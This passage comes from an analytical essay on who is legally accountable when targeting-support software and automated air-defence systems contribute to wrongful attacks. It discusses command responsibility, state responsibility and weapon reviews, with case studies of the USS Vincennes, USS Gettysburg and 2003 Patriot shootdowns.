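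Their other argument addresses that difficulty more directly, by saying that a "crime" in article 28 need only be the wrongful act, whatever the state of mind behind it. A commander often has to intervene before anyone can know who the offenders are or what they were thinking, so it would be strange if the duty to intervene depended on their guilt. On this view, command responsibility punishes the superior's own dereliction of duty. If that were right, the general could answer for the shed even though the approver made an honest mistake.

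The argument has some force as a description of the duty to prevent crimes, but it does not fit the text of the Rome Statute. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for crimes" that their forces committed, and the relevant crime is *intentionally* directing an attack against civilians. If nobody intended to attack civilians, the deaths were an accident of war, and a court that accepted the argument would convict a commander of a war crime that nobody had committed.

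### Punishing the commander's own carelessness

Legislators could instead make it an offence for a commander to carelessly put a system into service or fail to supervise its use. Spadaro doubts that this is necessary or useful. A negligence standard could make whoever is nominally in control liable every time, which would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault. She also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks it is unjust to convict commanders for an autonomous weapon's actions when they can neither predict nor punish those actions.

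This objection works well against automatic liability but much less well against a real test of negligence. If a test report showed that the software confuses fish crates with torpedo containers, a general who never opened it could still have predicted the error. Spadaro's own list of preventive measures indicates what reasonable care would involve. Commanders should have operators trained in how the system works, how it goes wrong and how to switch it off. They should decide how much automation a mission needs, limit where and when staff may use it, and collect reports on past attacks. They should also understand the technology well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. Spadaro cites Miller (2021) for this last requirement. Miller's *Command Responsibility* uses that doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

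To cover the shed case, any such offence would have to depend on the civilian deaths and the careless supervision, without requiring anyone else's guilt. Germany's code of international crimes already punishes commanders who negligently fail to supervise their subordinates, but only if a subordinate goes on to commit one of the crimes in the code. That charge would also fail if the approver acted honestly, because the approver would not have committed such a crime.

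Past errors can also change what a commander is expected to know. Spadaro writes that no one might be criminally responsible for the first unlawful attack caused by a malfunction, but that afterwards both operator and superior are on notice. To avoid liability, the superior might have to stop using the system until it is fixed. This reasoning would help most when a fault is easy to recognise and likely to recur. But convicting the next operator would still require proof of the state of mind that the crime demands, and a headquarters that records each bad strike as an isolated human error may never consider itself on notice.

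Navies take a simpler approach that does not involve criminal law. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship has a negligent collision. The Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. Filler thinks the same principle should apply to AI, and that any accountability gap comes from institutional choices rather than the technology. This approach can hold commanders accountable even when they have committed no crime. However, a general's superiors decide whether to remove that general, and they may have demanded the pace that led to the mistake.

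### Charging those who set the threshold and the pace

Prosecutors could also charge a senior officer directly for deciding how the system would be used, without relying on command responsibility. Article 57 of the Protocol binds planners, who can include the person who chose the minimum confidence score or the time allowed for each review. The case would then depend on what that officer did and knew, even if the approver was innocent.

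Suppose software lists 200 buildings as enemy depots when the minimum score is 0.90, and ten of them are civilian. A general who wants more targets lowers the minimum to 0.70, and the list grows to 500 buildings, of which 85 are civilian. The general's decision added 300 buildings, and 75 of those, or one in four, are civilian. The error rate for the whole list is only 17 per cent, up from 5 per cent, which may look tolerable in a briefing.

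If the general had seen these figures and did not order closer checks on the extra buildings, there would be a strong case that the general was reckless. The decision would also be easier to prove than a reviewer's state of mind during a 20-second review, because there would be a dated order and probably a briefing slide. At the ICC the prosecution would still have to prove intent, and the general could say that the analysts were supposed to catch the errors. That defence would be weak if the same general had also set the 20-second limit. If different officers made the two decisions, each could blame the other, and perhaps neither would have known enough to be guilty.

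Of the proposed reforms, this one requires the least change to the law and applies to the people with the most influence over the error rate. But it depends on states accepting recklessness as enough for the crime, and on armed forces keeping test results and a record of who changed the settings.

### When the state is responsible

State responsibility avoids most of these problems because it does not require a guilty individual. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then make full reparation, which can mean restoring what it took or damaged, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising.

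It is usually easy to attribute an act to a state in war. Under article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", even if they disobeyed orders. The Hague Convention of 1907 contains the same rule and binds the United States, which never ratified the Protocol. Lawyers debate whose act it is when a fully autonomous weapon attacks, the subject of Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* But when a decision-support system recommends an attack, an officer approves it and a crew fires the missile, and both belong to the armed forces. The company that wrote the software is usually not part of them, but the state chose to rely on its product.

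In the case of the shed, the breach would be the failure to verify the target. Spadaro points out that such a failure can make a state responsible without being a crime. The families could also combine several people's mistakes, none of them very serious. An analyst did not look closely at the yard, the database agency did not recheck an old entry, and a general allowed too little time. A claim against the state can treat these as one failure to do what was feasible, whereas a criminal court would have to examine each person's state of mind separately.

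An international commission applied this reasoning to a 1998 air attack in Ethiopia. That June, Eritrean aircraft attacking the airport at Mekele dropped cluster bombs on a school and the surrounding neighbourhood, killing dozens of civilians. The two countries later agreed to arbitrate their claims. In 2004, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission was not persuaded that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians, but still held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. The commission did not need to identify a guilty pilot or commander to reach that decision.

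But the state is not liable for every wrong target. If staff had checked the shed properly and the enemy had disguised it well, the attack would not have breached article 57. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can still breach the separate duty to attack only military objectives.

States rarely accept responsibility, mainly because nobody can make them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and state immunity usually blocks lawsuits against a state in another country's courts. Article 91 does not clearly give victims a right to bring claims themselves, so they often depend on their own government to do it. The attacking state also holds most of the evidence, including the target folder and software logs.

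A government has its own reasons not to admit fault voluntarily. If it admits that its staff checked one target too quickly, the families of people killed in other strikes will ask whether those targets were checked any better. It might have to reveal how it gathers intelligence, and the admission could encourage foreign prosecutors to investigate its soldiers. Paying without admitting fault avoids much of this. When a state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officers who decided how quickly targets were reviewed may be unaffected.

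### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol is also meant to prevent unlawful attacks, by making states review weapons before they enter service. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself. It does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it.

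It is unclear whether software that only recommends targets falls under this rule. It does not fire anything, but using it to select hundreds of buildings a day could reasonably count as a method of warfare. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, also notes that software changes after the review, and recommends that Australia repeat the review when a developer updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. One of its examples is the US government's break with Anthropic in February 2026, which led to litigation and showed that an armed force may suddenly have to change its supplier. Analysts might then see the same screen the next day with a different model behind it, whose errors nobody has measured in the field.

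Even a careful review might not have prevented the deaths in the shed, because reviewers can assess whether a classifier is accurate enough for its intended use but do not check every entry in the target database. A review can still help investigators afterwards. If reviewers approved the software only on condition that analysts compare each label with recent pictures, and a headquarters dropped that step to save time, investigators would know which decision to examine.

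### Duties without penalties

Under the official policies of the United States, Britain and NATO, people remain responsible. The quotations in the table are as The Cove reports them.

| Text | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal rules of the US defence department |
| British Joint Service Publication 936, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" | Internal rules of the Ministry of Defence |
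| NATO's principles on AI, revised in 2024 | "clear human responsibility shall apply" | Political commitment by the allies |
| Statement by 42 states to a UN expert group, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" | Position in negotiations |

None of these phrases comes with a penalty. A soldier who ignores an internal rule may face discipline under ordinary military law, but somebody would first have to show what the rule required. It is hard to prove that an officer used less than an "appropriate" level of judgement when the policy sets no minimum review time or list of checks. The 42 states ask for more with "meaningful" control, but an approver and a prosecutor could easily disagree about whether a 20-second review is meaningful.

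The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires people who authorise or operate weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war. It may not cover software that only proposes targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of a weapon system should change to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

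The directive may soon change. It was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but on June 5, 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version.

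The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility", to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and to allow a person to intervene. The department would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The bill places these duties on the department and sets no penalty for an officer who neglects them, but the records would make it much easier to find out who approved what. Filler warns that a log can show how a decision came about without making anyone answer for it.

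Forces that fight together must also settle whose policy applies. The Cove describes an Australian commander with 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software recommended and allied analysts studied for 16 hours. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia has not published an operational standard for this situation, but the commander is still answerable under Australian law. The allied analysts are outside the commander's chain of command, so if they made the mistake, the commander could not discipline them or be held criminally liable as their superior.

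## The inquiry into the USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was climbing on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated for US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the region, but the military punished nobody. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains his report and the comments of the three superiors who reviewed it.

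The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that connects a powerful radar to computers and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew in the control room had to do that, partly with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft and receives a code in reply. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Airliners answer in Mode III, but military aircraft can too, so a Mode III reply does not establish that an aircraft is civilian.

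The US Navy had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. Commanders expected an Iranian attack around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from Vincennes at about 9:45 that morning, and the cruiser opened fire on them at 10:13. One of its two guns then jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off desks in the control room. Captain Will Rogers gave most of his attention to the boats.

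### Seven minutes

The airliner took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late, and the ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the timetable of commercial flights but did not identify it as one of them. The airliner was transmitting code 6760 in Mode III.

About three minutes later, the supervisor saw a Mode II reply, code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member added an "F-14" tag to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The tactical information coordinator, who relayed aircraft data to the officers, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he still became convinced that it was an F-14.

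The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor's equipment sent its query to a small zone at a set distance, called a range gate. He had placed the gate over the airport area, and it did not follow the selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Fogarty's analysts found that he kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds after it left the airport, enough time to fly about seven miles at its speed of about 300 knots. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day because of atmospheric conditions, so a parked aircraft could have answered.

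At 10:21, the ship's air-warfare officer told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification himself. At about the same time, a man who had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare officer that the plane was a "possible COMAIR", or commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

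Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting any radar signals typical of a fighter. Then the coordinator began reporting that it was losing altitude. He repeated the warning at every gap on the circuit, and towards the end he was yelling. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

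The crew had broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and the pilot never replied. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian distress channel. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

### What the computers recorded

Technicians later extracted a second-by-second record from the ship's tapes. It differs sharply from what the crew reported or remembered.

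| | Recorded data | The crew's account |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as well as Mode III |
| Altitude 15 miles from the ship | 11,000 feet, climbing | One air controller remembered 7,700 feet |
| Altitude at launch, 10 miles away | 12,950 feet, climbing | Several remembered 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
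| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

Witnesses from USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, supported the recorded altitude and IFF mode. Two of them had thought the aircraft was a civilian flight and said they told an officer on their own ship, who did not remember hearing it. Some people aboard Vincennes also had the right figures, and broadcast warnings that put the aircraft at 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 at 10:21 and 10,000 at 10:22.

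Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator was so sure he was watching an F-14 that his mind rejected figures that did not fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken it for the altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his own display.

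Some later analysts suspect a mix-up over track numbers. The ship first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but its number later changed to 4131. At about 10:22, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got data on a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later gave for the airliner. Fogarty found that no other aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out someone looking up the old number. The similar speeds could be a coincidence.

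Some witnesses' memories added to the confusion. Fogarty concluded that one man who remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet was recalling the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Another operator who remembered the same figure said he had not been able to get it out of his mind.

### A letter of censure, withdrawn

Fogarty signed his report on July 28. He concluded that nobody in the Navy had been negligent or culpable and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. He recommended no discipline.

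General George Crist, the head of Central Command, agreed about Rogers but rejected the recommendation against discipline, according to a second copy released by the Department of Defense. He issued a nonpunitive letter of censure to the air-warfare officer for failing to make sure that what he told Rogers was accurate. The officer had passed on a subordinate's shouted reports as fact, though a quick look at his own console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He said that he had worked with these people, knew them to be reliable, and "had no reason to doubt them".

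Rogers had not checked either. He seldom used his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to read it, and Crist excused this as reasonable trust in a capable officer. Rogers was directing a gun battle and had made the air-warfare officer responsible for watching the aircraft. But Rogers had also reorganised the control room for the Gulf. Fogarty found that the new arrangement had the air-warfare officer handling air defence for both the ship and the wider force while making radio reports, which reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Crist censured the officer for not making a check that Rogers's reorganisation had made harder.

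Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed even the mild sanction of a nonpunitive letter. He did not think the officer was culpable, because nobody can double-check every report in battle. He also argued that such a letter is supposed to be private advice that does not affect a career, which was impossible after so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci accepted his arguments and ordered Crist to withdraw the letter on August 19. Yet Crowe had also written that the ship's air-warfare officers should confirm important reports, such as one that an aircraft is descending, especially just before the captain fires.

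Crowe thought the errors had probably not changed the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. But Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the regional guidance that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran an assumed enemy. Crist ordered that guidance corrected, but none of the reviewers proposed sanctioning the people who wrote it.

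Iran's share of the blame grew as the report went up the chain of command. Fogarty wrote that Iran "must share the responsibility" for letting an airliner fly close to a battle. Crowe assigned Iran the "principal responsibility" because he believed it had started the fight, and he also called the airliner's failure to answer the warnings significantly negligent. The control tower at Bandar Abbas committed a serious lapse by not warning the pilot about the fighting, but that does not explain why officers with a correct altitude in front of them acted on a false one.

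### A faulty design with nobody at fault

Fogarty called Aegis's performance "excellent" and said the system had worked as designed. He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's main computer. Crowe said nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

These statements show that the equipment did not break down, but they do not show that it was well designed. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from small consoles or rely on someone else to report it. The IFF query gate could stay over an airport after the selected aircraft had left. The supervisor's IFF unit could also show a reply that the main computer had not matched to any aircraft. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that the crew had to keep switching between it and a backup.

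Fogarty recommended that the head of the Navy reconsider the altitude display and look for a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft. After visiting a mock-up of the control room in Virginia with Carlucci, Crowe wrote that, to their inexperienced eyes, the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He asked for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and for more "human engineering" of the displays generally.

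The reviewers treated these as improvements and did not examine who had accepted the existing design. The four formal parties to the investigation were Less, Rogers and two of Rogers's officers. Some of the experts who analysed the tapes worked for Navy offices that ran the Aegis programme. They knew the system better than anyone, but they had an interest in the inquiry finding that it had worked.

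Because the Aegis computer had the right altitude, investigators could attribute the mistake to the crew. They then excused the crew because of stress and lack of time, and they did not fault the designers of Aegis because it had met its specification. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since linked accidents like this to the way armed forces buy software, but the 1988 investigators did not look into procurement. The outcome does not fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because the military protected its operators from blame, along with the people who had designed and approved the equipment.

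### Later criticism

The crew of Vincennes had told the airliner that the ship was in international waters. In July 1992, John Barry and Roger Charles reported in Newsweek that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters when it fired, and Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged this on the television programme Nightline. Readers could have worked this out from Fogarty's 1988 report, which put the wreckage 6.5 miles east of Hengham, an Iranian island, and the missile impact eight miles north of the ship. The ship must therefore have been about ten miles from the island, inside the 12-mile limit of Iran's territorial sea.

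Crowe denied a cover-up, and the ship's defenders argued that it had a right to defend itself against boats that had fired on its helicopter. The ship's position in Iranian waters does not affect whether the crew could have read the airliner's altitude correctly, but it makes it harder to blame Iran for letting the airliner fly near the battle.

Commander David Carlson, who commanded Sides that day, wrote in *Proceedings* magazine in 1989 that Rogers had been too aggressive in the weeks before the shooting. Rogers rejected such criticism and said he had acted to protect his ship. Fogarty's chronology supports him on one point, since a superior had ordered Vincennes north that morning to investigate the gunboats.

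In 1990, The Washington Post reported that Rogers had received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. The air-warfare officer had received two commendation medals, one for his whole tour and one for the fight with the gunboats. The Navy said that none of these awards was for shooting down the airliner. That may be true, and captains often receive such an award at the end of a tour, but Rogers's award also indicates that the Navy did not hold the deaths against him.

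### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, fired missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before a missile destroyed it, and a second missile passed just behind the other jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area.

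The identification friend or foe (IFF) system and Link 16, a network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew wrongly believed both were working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new shift had started without knowing about the IFF fault, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown aircraft.

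This time, the investigators blamed the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. They judged the decision by all the information available to him, whereas Fogarty had judged Rogers by the information he used. Under the Gettysburg standard, the correct altitude on the consoles would have counted against Rogers. The investigators also held that the Gettysburg captain could have understood the faults in his equipment and reduced the danger they posed.

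Another major finding concerned training. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, TWZ reports, and one official told investigators that a two-day joint exercise had been too short to learn from mistakes. Investigators still thought crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose.

Navy officials acknowledged the equipment problems to reporters. They said the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis since the incident. They praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly, but did not say whether anyone should be held accountable for supplying or accepting it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor training, backup and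 cohesion, and does not mention equipment.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" to the carrier's group from its poor equipment and limited proficiency. Superiors rarely admit this in writing, and there is no public sign that he faced any consequence.

It is also unclear what happened to the captain, Justin Hodges. TWZ and Air Force Times say the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025. In ordinary naval usage, the word means that a successor took over, though it sounds like a dismissal. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it in the ordinary sense. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), officials said he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. The Navy was much more open about the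 captain of Truman, whom it publicly removed for a loss of confidence after a collision in February. In the Gettysburg case, a senior officer told reporters that there had been "accountability actions" for all the operators involved, but saw no obligation to publish them.

### How far the Navy's findings can be trusted

The physical facts about Flight 655 are well established from good recordings, and witnesses on another ship supported them. They contradict the Navy's first account, in which Vincennes had shot down a descending F-14, and a service trying only to protect itself would have had little reason to publish them. But investigators never obtained the airliner's flight recorders, so they could not establish what the pilot had heard. They also could not extract data showing what Rogers and the air-warfare officer did at their consoles.

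The findings about blame are less reliable, because the people who made them were judging their own organisation. Fogarty worked on the staff of Crist, who commanded the forces involved. Fogarty judged that Less, who was under Crist's command, was right to agree to the attack. Crowe used his review to defend sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf, a decision Fogarty had not examined. This does not mean that they were dishonest, and Crist did overrule Fogarty to censure one of his own officers. But whether a mistake was "prudent" or "culpable" is partly a matter of judgement, and no engineer or representative of the families took part in that judgement.

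No inquiry could prove that Rogers would have held his fire if someone had told him the aircraft was climbing. Two inquiries 36 years apart also cannot establish why the Navy criticised the captain of Gettysburg more harshly than Rogers. The Gettysburg captain may have had more time and better information, or the Navy may have judged him more strictly because the aircraft was one of its own. Full disciplinary records might help settle this, but the Navy removed the names and any punishments from the Gettysburg report before releasing it.

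## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computers, whereas the crew of the Vincennes got the altitude wrong even though their computer had it right. The Royal Air Force, US Central Command and the US Army held inquiries, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole system. They found many faults in the equipment, the rules and the training, but no public record shows that the military punished anyone.

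### How Patriot identified a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch the screens. The battery reports to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director oversees several batteries. The computer classifies each object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The screen shows a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery.

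In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator intervenes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces this mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thought the mode unsuitable for a weapon that operates lower down, among friendly aircraft. In its 1984 guidance, the Army told crews not to use it. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception.

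In 2003, Patriot's main job was again to stop ballistic missiles, but many friendly aircraft were flying in the same airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine enemy missiles that Patriot had to engage. It reasoned that the radars of the about 60 deployed batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even one error per million observations would then produce a few misidentified aircraft.

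The two shootdowns were a tiny share of the 41,000 flights but 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. The second figure is closer to what a crew needs to know, because the crew has to decide only after a missile symbol has appeared.

### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

The battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked most of the information that could have corrected its computer's mistake. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board's findings, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could still query the encrypted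 Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so any anti-radiation missile shown on a Patriot screen was a false alarm.

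The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody, Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported. Some pilots had come to see Patriot as a danger. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes one who said Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis" and that the Army now had one fewer radar to target them with.

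Patriot crews were seeing ballistic missiles on their screens that did not exist. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, spent weeks with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and describes the experience in *Blue On Blue* (2004). Before the invasion, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They said afterwards that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document that Riggs cites shows that a battery in Jordan had also had false tracks before the war, but that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs puts the number of false tracks during the war in the hundreds. Even if there were only 200, the nine real missiles that Patriot engaged would have accounted for fewer than one in 20 of the missile symbols.

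After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before the system could fire. But they left the computers in automatic mode, so as soon as somebody made a launcher ready, the battery would fire at any target it had already selected.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home. Near Karbala, one battery reported an incoming missile, and the command post designated the track as hostile. Seconds later, a second battery also reported the missile and calculated that it was heading for the battery's own position. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".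 But the reports may not have been independent. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track, so this fault could cause two batteries to agree.

The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The battery launched two missiles, and one or both hit White's F/A-18. Hawley believes that the radar track was false, with no real missile there, and that the interceptor's seeker found nothing and picked up the jet instead.

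Riggs's unnamed sources also say the crew could have pressed a key to check the target's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. These details are hard to confirm because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had no second-by-second record like the one from the Vincennes.

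### What the inquiries concluded

The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the IFF procedures, and the battery's isolation. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, poor planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

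The board particularly criticised the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. It thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. It also thought the rules of engagement, which the soldiers had followed, were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence. The soldiers were "fully trained", but their training had covered generic threats and not how to recognise a false alarm. British defence sources told The Times that the crew was inexperienced, which is compatible with having completed the training.

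Central Command and the British both announced their findings in May 2004. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Each country's public account gave most attention to the other's mistakes, although the British also ordered changes to their own cockpit warnings. Both accounts are plausible, since a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack and tighter classification criteria might well have.

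The F/A-18 inquiry took more than 20 months, partly because General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, asked for a review of its findings. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a December 2004 news report preserved by NBC News Clone, quotes the published summary's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". The summary did not specify which procedures were violated or by whom.

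| Inquiry | Main findings | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| RAF board, Tornado | Eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot | None in the published recommendations |
| Central Command, Tornado | IFF failure; crew followed procedure and was not negligent | Nobody charged or disciplined |
| Central Command, F/A-18 | Two batteries and the command post misidentified the jet; soldiers broke launch procedures | No discipline "warranted" |
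| US Army board, both shootdowns | Training too limited; the tactical director could have aborted the attack on the F/A-18 | Reprimand recommended for the tactical director |
| Defense Science Board, all three incidents | Poor IFF, poor sharing of information, and too much automatic operation | None proposed in the public summary |

### Whether anyone was punished for the F/A-18

A Central Command spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post that there were no plans to punish anyone. She gave no reasons and said she did not know the outcome of Abizaid's review. The military had cleared the Patriot crew in the Tornado case because the crew had followed procedure, so it is strange that the military also decided against disciplining soldiers who broke procedure and killed a pilot.

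The Army came closer to punishing someone than Frushour's statement suggests. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, because there had been enough evidence to abort the attack after the missiles launched. Hawley does not say whether a general issued the reprimand, and no public record shows that one did. Frushour's statement does not fully rule it out, because the Army treats such a letter as an administrative measure and might not have counted it as discipline.

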